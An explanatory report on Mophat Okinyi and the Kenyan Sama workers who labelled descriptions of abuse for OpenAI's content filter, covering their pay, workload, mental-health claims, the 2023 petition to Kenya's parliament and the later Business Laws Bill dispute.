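# Mophat Okinyi and the Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI

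## Okinyi's job at Sama and the OpenAI contract

Mophat Okinyi is a Kenyan labour organiser who used to work for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company that hired people in Nairobi to prepare data for technology firms. He worked there on a project for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Between November 2021 and March 2022, Sama's staff read passages describing violence, hatred and sexual abuse, and sorted them into categories so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. Okinyi has since said publicly that the work harmed the people who did it. He helped start a union for content moderators and data workers, founded the organisation Techworker Community Africa with colleagues, and in July 2023 joined three other former Sama workers in a petition to Kenya's National Assembly. Sama announced in November 2026 that it was winding down.

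The OpenAI project had two main grades of worker, agents who labelled the text and quality analysts who checked their labels. Okinyi was a quality analyst on a team led by Richard Mathenge, according to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. Mathenge had joined Sama in 2021 to pick out people and vehicles in laser-scanner images for self-driving cars, and moved to OpenAI's text when that project ended. His team sorted passages into categories that included child sexual abuse, erotic content and illegal content, so it was presumably the team Sama had assigned to sexual abuse. Two other teams dealt with hate speech and violence.

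Okinyi checked other people's labels, but according to TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024), a short profile, he also had to read and label thousands of such descriptions. Sundance Collab's *Mophat Okinyi*, a biographical note, calls him a former content moderator, as reporters often do. The term is imprecise, because a content moderator usually decides whether a post may stay on a website, whereas Sama's staff did data labelling, which meant sorting examples for a machine to learn from.

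### How labelled text becomes a filter

The need for the labels began with GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor. OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it was prone to producing the kind of violent, sexist and racist remarks that such text contains. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), in TIME magazine, reported that hundreds of people would have needed decades to go through the text by hand. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Karen Hao, a reporter who met some of the Kenyan workers, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that the company was trying to sell its models more widely and realised that racist abuse from them would cause a public-relations crisis.

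OpenAI took its method from social media companies such as Facebook. People read passages of text and label each one as, for example, sexual abuse, hate speech or harmless. A separate model, called a toxicity classifier, then trains on the labelled passages until it can assign the same categories to text that nobody has read. The classifier can catch an abusive answer from ChatGPT before the user sees it. It can also pick out passages to remove from scraped text before the next model trains on it. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees in Kenya had contributed to a detection tool that OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work had also helped clean training data.

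TheWrap describes the job differently, as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a chatbot's answers and further training shifts the chatbot itself towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's statement fits work on a classifier much better. In Scientific American, Hao also treats the Kenyan filter work and human feedback as separate parts of the industry.

In August 2022, OpenAI published *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how it builds such a classifier. The paper refers only to unnamed "data vendors", so it illustrates the method but does not show where Sama's labels ended up. The main difficulty was that harmful text is rare. In a sample of what users typed into OpenAI's models, 0.04 per cent of cases included self-harm and 0.017 per cent included hateful threats, so a labeller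 working through random text would spend nearly the whole day on harmless passages.

The team therefore used the current version of the classifier to choose what the labellers should read. It scored a large volume of text, and the labellers received some passages picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classification was least certain. The team then retrained the classifier with the new labels added and repeated the cycle. In a test of this procedure, about 40 per cent of the selected passages belonged in at least one harmful category, against 3.4 per cent of the random ones. The method saves the developer a lot of labelling, but it also means that labellers read far more abuse in a working day, whoever employs them.

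When Markov and colleagues added 60,000 labelled passages from real use to a training set of public and artificial examples, the classifier's score on self-harm rose from 0.086 to 0.621, on a scale where 1 means that it finds every such passage with no false alarms. They also found that vague instructions made labellers rely on their own judgement, which made the labels inconsistent and harder for the model to learn from. OpenAI held regular sessions to settle doubtful cases. Perrigo found one such case in the Sama project's documents. In March 2022 an employee was reading a long explicit story in which a character's consent became unclear. The employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence, but the document contains no reply.

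Models have since taken over some of the labelling. In 2022, when Markov and colleagues added a large amount of machine-written text that no person had labelled, the classifier got worse. Interviewed in August 2023 for CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Perrigo cited an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4 moderated content roughly as well as a human. But *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Kenyan workers were still doing AI training and moderation.

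### TIME's investigation and the contracts

Most of what the public knows about the Sama project comes from an investigation TIME published on 18 January 2023. Perrigo, who reported it, had written about Sama's moderators for Facebook a year earlier and told CJR about learning only afterwards that OpenAI had also been a client. The evidence was hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviews with four Sama employees who worked on the project. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods.

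Okinyi's name does not appear in that article. He may have been one of the four, but its anonymous quotations cannot count as his testimony. TIME profiled him in September 2024 and disclosed in the profile that its owner, Marc Benioff, is chief executive of Salesforce, which has invested in Sama. If that interest influenced the reporting, it probably helped Sama.

According to documents Perrigo reviewed, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI began sending text in November 2021 and sent tens of thousands of passages in all, ranging from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Hao says in Scientific American that OpenAI generated some of the text by prompting its own models to write the worst content they could, so that the workers would see a wider range of examples.

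TIME reported that about three dozen people did the labelling, and The Guardian later gave the number as 51. The totals may differ in whom they include, such as supervisors or people who joined for only part of the project. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing companies it uses, so other firms may have labelled text for the same filter. The workers and Sama disagree about how much each person had to read in a shift and how much counselling the company provided.

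### Who got the $12.50

Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Accounts differ on how much of that reached the workers. The table gives the take-home pay that Perrigo calculated using information from employees and documents, and the figures that a Sama spokesperson gave in reply.

| Worker | Whose figure | Take-home pay per hour | $12.50 as a multiple of it | Share of the $12.50 |
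|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, minimum | Perrigo | $1.32 | 9.5 | 11% |
| Agent exceeding all targets | Perrigo | $1.44 | 8.7 | 12% |
| Quality analyst meeting all targets | Perrigo | up to $2.00 | 6.3 | 16% |
| Lowest-paid worker | Sama | $1.46 | 8.6 | 12% |
| Highest-paid worker | Sama | $3.74 | 3.3 | 30% |

TIME's and Sama's lowest hourly figures differ by 14 cents. Their highest figures differ more, and Sama's spokesperson declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. Sama's range may include team leaders, for whom Perrigo gives no figure. According to TIME, workers in Okinyi's grade could earn up to $2 an hour, but the article doesn't give Okinyi's own pay.

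The hourly figures are also approximate, because Sama paid by the month. Three employees told Perrigo that an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings, or $170. Agents also received a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. Salary and bonus together come to $240, which is $1.33 an hour before tax over 20 nine-hour shifts, or $1.21 over 22. Without the bonus, the rate over 22 shifts is 86 cents. These differences may explain why Mathenge told TheWrap that the team earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less.

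Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but Perrigo cites the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, $1.52 an hour. An agent's take-home pay was below that even if they exceeded every target, and so was the lowest figure Sama gave. The comparison is a little unfair to Sama if the legal minimum is a pre-tax amount, as is usual.

The difference between the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid and the $1.32 that the worker took home is not Sama's profit margin, because Sama also had to fund the tax on the worker's pay. Sama's spokesperson told Perrigo that the rate covered "all costs", including infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the quality analysts and team leaders who worked alongside the agents.

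Sama's explanation can be partly tested by assuming that every hour of an agent's work needed a full hour of a quality analyst's, which is surely an overestimate. At the highest rates Perrigo reports for the two grades, they would together take home $3.44, leaving about $9 of the $12.50 for tax, benefits, team leaders, offices, management and profit. So most of OpenAI's money did not become take-home pay for the people who read the text. Perrigo's article gives no breakdown of the costs, so Sama's project accounts would be needed to determine how much was profit.

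At $12.50 an hour, the contracts' $200,000 would pay for 16,000 hours of work. Three dozen people on nine-hour shifts would work that many hours in about ten weeks, yet the contracts were to run until about November 2022. Perhaps the teams were at full strength for only part of the period. Or perhaps Sama billed OpenAI for the agents' hours but not for the checking. In that case, Sama received less than $12.50 for each hour worked, and the multiples in the table overstate the gap.

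OpenAI told TheWrap that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. That wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI thought the money went to the workers or only to Sama. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing the workers' pay.

### Why the work ended early

Sama delivered its last batch of labelled text in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to expire. Both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000. OpenAI said the partnership was worth about $150,000.

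Sama attributes the break to a different project. In February 2022 it had begun a pilot for OpenAI, apparently unconnected with ChatGPT, to collect violent and sexual images, some of them illegal under American law. Sama told Perrigo that OpenAI had sent the instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work had started. Its staff in East Africa objected, and Sama says that it stopped the pilot at once, gave notice on all its other work for OpenAI, and dismissed the people who had failed to vet the request. OpenAI agreed that it had received a sample of 1,400 images. It blamed a miscommunication, and said that it had never wanted the most serious category and had not opened the material in question.

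Managers gave four Sama employees another reason for the decision, the publicity from Perrigo's story about Sama's Facebook moderators, which TIME had published on 14 February 2022. The moderators watched footage of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. The documents give the managers' explanation some support. Internal messages show executives struggling with the fallout, and a Lufthansa subsidiary wanted any trace of its dealings with Sama removed from Sama's website. On 17 February Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."

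Gonzalez gives no reason in the message as Perrigo quotes it. The message came three days after the Facebook story, but the image pilot was in the same month, so the dates alone don't show which account is right. The two accounts could also both be true, since Sama was already in trouble over its treatment of moderators and had good reason to drop a client whose new project involved illegal images. OpenAI mentioned neither cause to TheWrap. It said it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and Sama had replied that it was leaving content moderation.

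Sama's human resources staff told the workers about the decision at a meeting in late February, saying the company did not want to expose its employees to such content again. One worker told Perrigo that they had replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Sama moved most of them to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had been worth more than a quarter of an agent's regular monthly pay. Others lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would end its content moderation and all its work on text, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, with the loss of about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

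## What Okinyi says the work did, and how the companies reply

In Ding's *The Human Cost of AI*, an undated interview, Okinyi recalls passing some tests, taking two weeks of training and feeling "very excited" about the job. He then spent his shifts on sexual material, much of it describing crimes, including rape and the abuse of children. He says he could classify more than 700 "texts and paragraphs" a day.

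Okinyi told TheWrap that the work led to insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife left him after seeing him change. "It destroyed my mental health," he said. He was still struggling with trauma at the time of that interview, more than a year after Sama delivered its last batch of text to OpenAI. He also said he felt good seeing so many people use ChatGPT.

Other people from the project describe similar effects. Mathenge told TheWrap that the team grew withdrawn and lost interest in coming to work. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them, and one kept having visions of a scene he had read about. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023), quality analysts in Kenya told Hao that their mental well-being had suffered. Kenyan workers told CBS News much the same about projects for Meta and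 OpenAI.

Some of these people may be counted twice, because Perrigo's four were anonymous. But there were at least four of them on a project of a few dozen people, so Okinyi's reaction was probably not an isolated case. It is unclear how common such reactions were, since workers who felt fine had less reason to talk to reporters. Neither TheWrap nor TIME mentions a medical diagnosis in Okinyi's case.

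In later interviews he talks more about the industry than about his own health. ICTworks' *African Digital Colonialism* (2025) introduces him as having experienced harsh conditions and low wages, then turns to AI's effects on tech workers in general. In *The Resistance to Big Tech AI is Coming from Nairobi*, an interview published by Strong Brand Social, a marketing firm that donates to his organisation, he asks businesses to think of AI as "a system with human consequences".

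### How much each person read

Okinyi's 700 is the highest of three published figures for a day's work. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and a Sama spokesperson said the number was 70. The table shows how much time each figure would allow per passage without breaks, and how many words a person could read in that time at 240 words a minute, an ordinary silent reading speed for an adult.

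| Passages per shift | Whose figure | Time per passage | Words readable in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Okinyi | 46 seconds | 185 |
| 250 | Workers, upper figure | 2 min 10 s | 520 |
| 150 | Workers, lower figure | 3 min 36 s | 860 |
| 70 | Sama | 7 min 43 s | 1,850 |

The passages ran from 100 to well over 1,000 words, so nobody could read 700 in full unless nearly all were short. The workers' figure is demanding but possible if most passages were a few hundred words long. Sama's figure would leave time to spare on most passages, which seems hard to reconcile with the workers' complaint that they were too busy to see a counsellor.

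Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift also fits the size of the project better than the workers' 150 to 250. OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000, which at the agreed rate pays for 12,000 hours, or some 1,330 shifts. At 70 passages a shift, the workers would have labelled about 93,000, which matches Perrigo's "tens of thousands". At 150 to 250, they would have labelled between 200,000 and 330,000, which matches only if several people read each passage. This is quite possible, because developers often collect more than one label for the same item to catch mistakes. Sama may also be giving an average, and the workers a target for a busy day. OpenAI told Perrigo that it set no productivity targets, so any target came from Sama.

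If Okinyi had read 700 passages every working day for four months, he would have read about 60,000, a large part of everything OpenAI sent to all three teams. So he probably didn't read 700 in full on a normal day.

His job as a quality analyst might explain the number, because checking other people's labels is faster than labelling from scratch. An analyst who reviewed the whole output of three to five agents, each labelling 150 to 250 passages, would handle around 700. This is conjecture, and Okinyi's statement to Ding that he classified the texts counts somewhat against it. His phrase "texts and paragraphs" suggests he may instead have counted the paragraphs of longer passages separately. Either way, the exposure could have been severe, since a person who skims 700 descriptions of abuse may come across more scenes than one who reads 70 carefully.

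### Warning, counselling and refusal

OpenAI says it left the workers' mental health to Sama. It told both Perrigo and TheWrap that its "previous understanding" was that Sama would offer wellness programmes and individual counselling, let workers opt out of any work without penalty, limit their exposure to explicit content, and have people with specific training handle sensitive material. OpenAI also told TheWrap that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions. TheWrap doesn't say when, and the only answer it reports is that Sama was leaving content moderation.

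Okinyi had training, but he doesn't say in the Ding interview whether it prepared him for the worst of the material. The workers must have had some notice, because Sama paid them a monthly bonus for explicit content. But "explicit" could mean ordinary pornography, and someone who agreed to read that had not necessarily agreed to read about child abuse. A fuller warning might not have changed who took the job. Mathenge told TheWrap that during the pandemic, finding work in a developing country was "a blessing in itself", and weighing the trade-offs first sounded to him like a luxury.

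The accounts conflict most directly on counselling. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said sessions with "wellness" counsellors were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said Sama's managers had repeatedly denied requests for individual sessions. A Sama spokesperson called it "incorrect" that employees had only group sessions, and said they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. According to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*, several of the workers who petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023 also said Sama gave them little psychological support, which Sama denied.

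Okinyi goes further in the Ding interview and blames "corrupt leaders who didn't give us access to mental health support". Mathenge gave TheWrap a milder account, saying that a counsellor did turn up at some point but seemed unqualified and asked basic questions such as people's names. So Sama provided some counselling, and the dispute is about whether workers could use it and whether it was any good.

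Sama's reply is mostly about what employees were entitled to, but a worker who is entitled to see a therapist at any time can still lose commission by leaving the desk. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found a similar gap between entitlement and practice at other companies. Employers always gave moderators some kind of support, but TikTok moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their "wellness breaks" to see the in-house psychologist. Sama's appointment records and the therapists' licences would settle most of the argument.

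The pay structure makes OpenAI's understanding about refusal doubtful. Sama withdrew the bonus for explicit content from the workers it moved in 2022. If it did the same to anyone who asked to move, opting out would have meant a large pay cut. Someone who skipped only the worst passages might have kept the bonus but fallen behind on speed. Neither Perrigo nor TheWrap quotes a worker who tried to refuse, so it is unclear what Sama would have done. OpenAI also gave no figure for the limit on exposure, and it is hard to see how a limit could have worked for a team that labelled only text about sexual abuse.

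Sama also responded to Okinyi's account of his health when TIME profiled him in 2024. A spokesperson said that claims of mental health problems or family breakdown "were not brought to our attention during the time of employment". That may well be true of formal complaints. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Silent Toll of AI Safety* explains that mental health is taboo in many African cultures, and that a moderator who seeks help may fear looking weak or even possessed. Workers who depended on the job had another reason to keep quiet. Sama's response also doesn't cover illness that became clear only after people had left.

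But Sama had other ways of finding out. Mathenge, one of its team leaders, says he could tell when his team was not doing well, although TheWrap doesn't report whether he told anyone above him. If managers did turn down requests for individual counselling, they knew that at least one person wanted it. Sama also told the workers it was ending the project because it did not want to expose them to such content again, which suggests that by then it regarded the work as harmful, whatever it knew about Okinyi.

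### Research on lasting harm

OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists the insomnia, anxiety and depression that Okinyi describes among the risks to online content reviewers. The research behind such lists is about content moderators, most of whom review images and video for social media. None of the studies discussed here examined the people who labelled text for OpenAI.

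The closest comparison is with Facebook moderators in Nairobi, many of whom worked for Sama. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical report from Kenya in which more than 140 Facebook moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which memories of a traumatic event keep intruding and the person avoids reminders of it. The diagnoses are evidence in a lawsuit. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* reports that more than 140 former moderators from Sama's site are suing Meta and Sama, so the people diagnosed chose to sue and stand to gain from a diagnosis.

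Even so, 140 cases are too many to dismiss as a few unlucky ones. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 4 per cent of people exposed to potentially traumatic events develop PTSD. At that rate, 140 cases would mean Sama had employed 3,500 Facebook moderators. It laid off between 200 and 260 when it gave up the work, and although others had left earlier, 3,500 seems far too many.

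The cause is harder to establish, because without an assessment from before the moderators started, a doctor can't be sure how much of the illness came from the job. Sama recruited moderators across sub-Saharan Africa, and the Platform Cooperativism Consortium points out that many African workers come from places with a history of conflict. Some may have arrived with symptoms, or been more vulnerable to footage of war.

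Abdelkadir and colleagues also surveyed 134 moderators in East, West and North Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on TikTok or on Meta's platforms. The moderators answered ten standard questions about their distress over the past week. The answers of 55 per cent indicated severe or moderate-to-severe distress. The share was 78 per cent among those from Meta and 47 per cent among those from TikTok. On average, the African moderators were more distressed than moderators surveyed in other regions. In 15 follow-up interviews, moderators blamed poor pay, expired work permits and ineffective wellness programmes as well as the content.

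Former moderators in the survey were more distressed than current ones, and the paper treats this as a sign of long-term harm, but there are other explanations. All 49 Meta moderators had left, so if the comparison included them, it partly compared Meta with TikTok. People who became ill may also have been more likely to leave, and unemployment is itself distressing. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

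In Seattle, Gauthier and colleagues had trained interviewers assess 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 people. The comparison group labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see anything disturbing. Five of the moderators scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but only one met the criteria in the clinical interviews. Questionnaires may therefore overstate the number of PTSD cases, which is a reason to give the Kenyan diagnoses more weight than survey results.

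The Seattle moderators were still worse off than the comparison group. Interviewers rated their PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder such as depression. That multiple is very uncertain because there were only 19 moderators. More than half of them earned at least $90,000 a year, so they were also in a very different position from Sama's staff. The study used data labellers as its unexposed group, so it gives no direct evidence about people who label descriptions of abuse.

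The same team surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors abroad, in a study aimed at India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About a quarter scored above the cut-off for PTSD and nearly half above the one for depression. The hours a day they spent on distressing material did not clearly predict either condition, but those who rated their workplace culture as poor tended to be more depressed. Two earlier surveys by Spence and colleagues, summarised by Gauthier and colleagues, however, found more distress among moderators with more exposure. If the workplace matters as much as the newer results suggest, the dispute over counselling at Sama may be more important than the one over 70 or 700 passages. But the link between depression and workplace ratings may also arise because depressed people judge their employers more harshly.

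A study that followed people from before their first shift could separate these possibilities, but *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that long-term research on moderators is limited. Gauthier and colleagues reassessed their Seattle group after three months, but everyone in it had already been doing the job for at least three months when the study began.

It is also harder to say whether Okinyi and his colleagues could have PTSD, because they worked with text. The diagnostic manual that Gauthier and colleagues used allows for PTSD in people whose work repeatedly exposes them to "aversive details" of traumatic events, including through electronic media. A written account of a real crime could presumably count. But at least one of the passages that Sama's staff labelled came from an erotic fiction site, and OpenAI's own models had written others. It is unclear whether an invented scene can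 count as a traumatic event, however much it upsets the reader. Depression and panic disorder can be diagnosed without a traumatic event, and they are closer to the symptoms that Okinyi reports.

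## The 2023 petition and the dispute over who is responsible

In July 2023 Okinyi and three other former Sama workers took their complaints to Kenya's National Assembly, the lower house of parliament. The others were Richard Mathenge, who had led his team on the OpenAI project, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya. According to *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023), they acted for the whole team. Their lawyer was Mercy Mutemi of the Nairobi firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates (the American news site Truthout calls her Mercy Sumbi). Foxglove, a British non-profit that campaigns on technology, supported them.

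The 2023 petition was a request to parliament, although Musau refers to the papers as "court documents". Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* reported that the four had not sued OpenAI or Sama. Parliament can investigate companies and change the law, but it does not award damages, and none of the demands in the news reports was for money.

The petitioners said Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not properly describe the job. They said they had received no psychological support during the project and had developed PTSD, depression, anxiety and other conditions. They also said that when the work for OpenAI ended, Sama sent them home even though they were already ill, and without paying everything it owed them.

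Some of the petition's claims go further than other accounts. Mathenge himself told TheWrap that a counsellor had turned up, so "no support" probably means no useful support. Sama also moved most of the team to other projects, so what the four described cannot have happened to everyone they spoke for. The complaint about the contracts should be the easiest to check, but the news reports don't quote any of the contracts.

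### What they wanted parliament to do

Musau and Nairobi News give the same six demands. The petitioners asked the National Assembly to:

- investigate working conditions at Sama and at other companies in Kenya that do content moderation and AI work for firms such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected the young Kenyans who did this work;
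- propose withdrawing the licences of companies that contribute to exploitation;
- pass a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work;
- amend the Employment Act to protect workers hired through outsourcing arrangements;
- amend the law on occupational health so that exposure to harmful content counts as an occupational hazard.

The inquiry may have been the most valuable of these, because the disputed facts are mostly in company records. Kenya's constitution lets parliamentary committees summon witnesses and demand documents. A committee could have asked Sama for its counselling records and its accounts for the OpenAI project, although it would have had little power over OpenAI in San Francisco. It could also have found out how much the workers had to read. In *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (Wangari, 2024), Mathenge gave yet another figure, 250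 to 350 pages a day.

Withdrawing licences would have harmed Sama and its employees, and OpenAI could have taken its work to another country. The petitioners do not seem to have wanted the industry to leave. Mathenge told Wangari that bringing in investors to reduce youth unemployment was "a good thing", provided people had decent working conditions. Perhaps the petitioners were relying more on the threat of withdrawal than on withdrawal itself.

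The last demand was for the law to name harmful content as a hazard. Musa Nyandusi, the Ministry of Labour's secretary for occupational safety and health, told Wangari that employers already have a general duty to keep workplaces safe. But a worker who relies on that duty has to persuade someone that text can be dangerous, as a machine can. If the law named the hazard, the argument could move on to what the employer had done about it. Nyandusi said the government had recognised loopholes in its safety policy and new challenges in the workplace, but he did not promise this change.

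### Whether the client or the contractor owes a duty of care

The petitioners based their demands on a broader objection to outsourcing. They said American technology companies used it to export dangerous work to young Kenyans, who were poorly paid, got too little care, and could be disposed of "at will".

On the OpenAI project, OpenAI supplied the text, decided what it wanted labelled and kept the resulting filter. Sama hired the readers, paid them and arranged the counselling. OpenAI could most easily have reduced the exposure, by sending fewer or milder passages, but it had no employment contract with the readers. Sama did, but it was working for a fixed hourly fee and presumably could not bill for the time employees spent with a counsellor. SOMO's *Kenya*, from a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, describes the same complaint in a moderator's 2022 lawsuit against Meta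 and Sama.

Before the petition, OpenAI said that Sama managed the workers' pay and mental health care. Its response to the petition, reported in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, was more conciliatory. A spokesperson acknowledged that this was "challenging work" and said OpenAI set and shared its own ethical and wellness standards because the work had to be done "humanely and willingly". The company did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims about illness and missing support.

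The two answers are compatible, because a client can set standards and leave a contractor to meet them. But if OpenAI says it sets standards for the workers' welfare, it can't as easily treat their welfare as purely Sama's responsibility. Whether OpenAI checked that Sama was meeting the standards then matters, and neither TheWrap nor ITWeb Africa reports an inspection. It is also unclear whether the standards existed in 2021.

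Sama had already defended its counselling to TIME. When Wangari asked about the petition in 2024, a spokesperson added that Sama had left content moderation in March 2023, had not completed its "pilot project" with OpenAI, and could not speak to what OpenAI was doing for moderators. OpenAI had by then referred questions about the workers' care to Sama. Sama's spokesperson said little about 2021 and 2022, and "pilot" is an odd description of three contracts and several months of labelling, unless the term referred only to the image collection that Sama abandoned.

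There is still a reasonable case for holding the contractor responsible. Sama's managers were in the building and could see who was struggling, change the shifts and send someone home, which OpenAI could not do from California. Contractors might also take less care if clients had to answer for everything. A company that buys a service doesn't normally become the employer of everyone who provides it.

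The case for also holding the client responsible is strongest where the contractor cannot fix the problem or pay for it. Sama could not make the text less violent, and a contractor that spends more on care may lose the contract to a cheaper rival. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability over working conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Sama is closing, which may make it harder for workers to recover money if their only claim is against the company. Parliament could avoid this by making both companies liable to the worker and letting them divide the cost in their contract.

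Okinyi has since held more parties responsible, including the leaders he blames for the lack of counselling and the businesses that use AI, which are a step further removed from the labellers than OpenAI is.

### The government's case and the Business Laws Bill

The Kenyan government sees outsourcing mainly as a source of jobs. Wangari cites a 2021 survey by the Kenya Private Sector Alliance, a business group, which found that at least 1.2 million Kenyans worked online. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which monitors companies' conduct, describes a $10 million pledge by an outsourcing investor that came with 2,000 jobs. It adds that such jobs depend on foreign clients, whose priorities can change.

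President William Ruto has argued that lawsuits put these jobs at risk. Mutura (2025) reported in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* that Ruto told a town hall meeting in Nairobi that Sama had come to him for protection after workers sued it, and had planned to move to Uganda. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to say it might leave, so the plan is weak evidence of what Sama would have done. But the risk to jobs is real, because labelling needs little more than computers and people who read English.

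Ruto's promised remedy was the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, sponsored by Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader. Its text is dated 11 November 2024, about two months after Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. Cheruiyot said the Ministry of Trade had collected the changes from industry to make Kenya more attractive to investors, according to the news site Kenyans.co.ke. The Standard's *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* reported that he also said Kenyan labour law would still apply to employment disputes.

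Clauses 10 to 12 of the Bill deal with outsourcing and would amend the two laws that the petitioners had wanted to change. Most of the Bill is about other matters, such as investment certificates, affordable housing and counterfeit goods. The table compares the petitioners' three requests for legislation with the Bill as introduced, using the text in *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) from Mzalendo, a group that tracks Kenya's parliament.

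| The petitioners' request | The Bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| A law on outsourcing harmful technology work | Outsourcing companies must provide tools and equipment and answer employees' claims; no rules on harmful work |
| Protection for outsourced workers in the Employment Act | The definition of "employee" includes people who work for outsourcing companies, remotely or on site |
| Exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard | Safety law covers outsourced employees and remote workplaces; no mention of harmful content |

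The new definition would do little for someone like Okinyi, who had a salary and worked directly for Sama, but it would help people whose status is less clear because they work from home. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, defended it by saying that the current Employment Act assumed a letter of appointment and a physical workplace, which made it hard for companies to take on remote workers.

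The dispute over liability is mostly about clause 11, which would make an outsourcing company responsible for "any claim" its employees made about their employment contracts. The company could not defend itself by arguing that somebody else had benefited from the work. If a labeller sued Sama over unpaid wages, for example, Sama could not argue that the labels had gone to OpenAI.

The workers who oppose the Bill say this would make the contractor solely liable and protect the foreign client. The Bill as introduced does not contain the word "solely" or expressly stop workers from suing a client. The clause also covers only claims about the employment contract, so workers might still be able to sue a client for violating their constitutional rights. But their fear is reasonable, because if the law makes the contractor responsible for "any claim", a client's lawyers can argue that parliament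 has decided who should pay, and a judge might agree. Adding a sentence that preserves claims against clients would remove most of the doubt.

TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the same proposal as a way to hold contractors to account. That is also a fair reading, since contractors would lose a defence, but it makes Ruto's description of the law puzzling. He assured Sama that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", yet the Bill as introduced would have made the company easier to sue. The client might have gained instead. Either Ruto misdescribed the Bill or he expected a different version of it.

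He also said the law had already changed. The workers date his public promise to 9 December 2024, and the Senate did not give the Bill its first reading until March 2025. Cheruiyot's Bill may have been confused with another Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which began in the National Assembly and which Mzalendo lists as signed into law on 11 December 2024.

### The High Court challenge

The Senate passed Cheruiyot's Bill in August 2025. By early September, 35 tech workers had challenged it in the High Court with the support of The Oversight Lab, which investigates technology companies' treatment of workers. The workers who brought the challenge included content moderators, ride-hailing drivers and people who trained algorithms.

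They argued that the Senate had failed to consult the public as the constitution requires and had ignored the comments they sent in. They also said technology companies and their contractors had lobbied for the Bill after failing to stop the lawsuit against Meta and Sama. According to Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, they said the majority leader had confirmed that companies were threatening to withdraw investment unless the Bill passed. They asked the court to declare the Senate's process unconstitutional and to stop the National Assembly from considering the Bill.

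Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the case as premature (Lawi, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*, June 2026). He reasoned that the Bill was not yet law and the National Assembly could still amend or reject it, so any harm to the workers remained uncertain. They could still put their views to the Assembly, and he said they could return to court if a violation occurred.

The ruling therefore left the workers' main complaints undecided. Mwamuye did not rule on whether the Senate had consulted properly or whether parliament may shift liability from a client to a contractor. The workers had gone to court before the Bill passed in order to stop it early, and they lost that chance.

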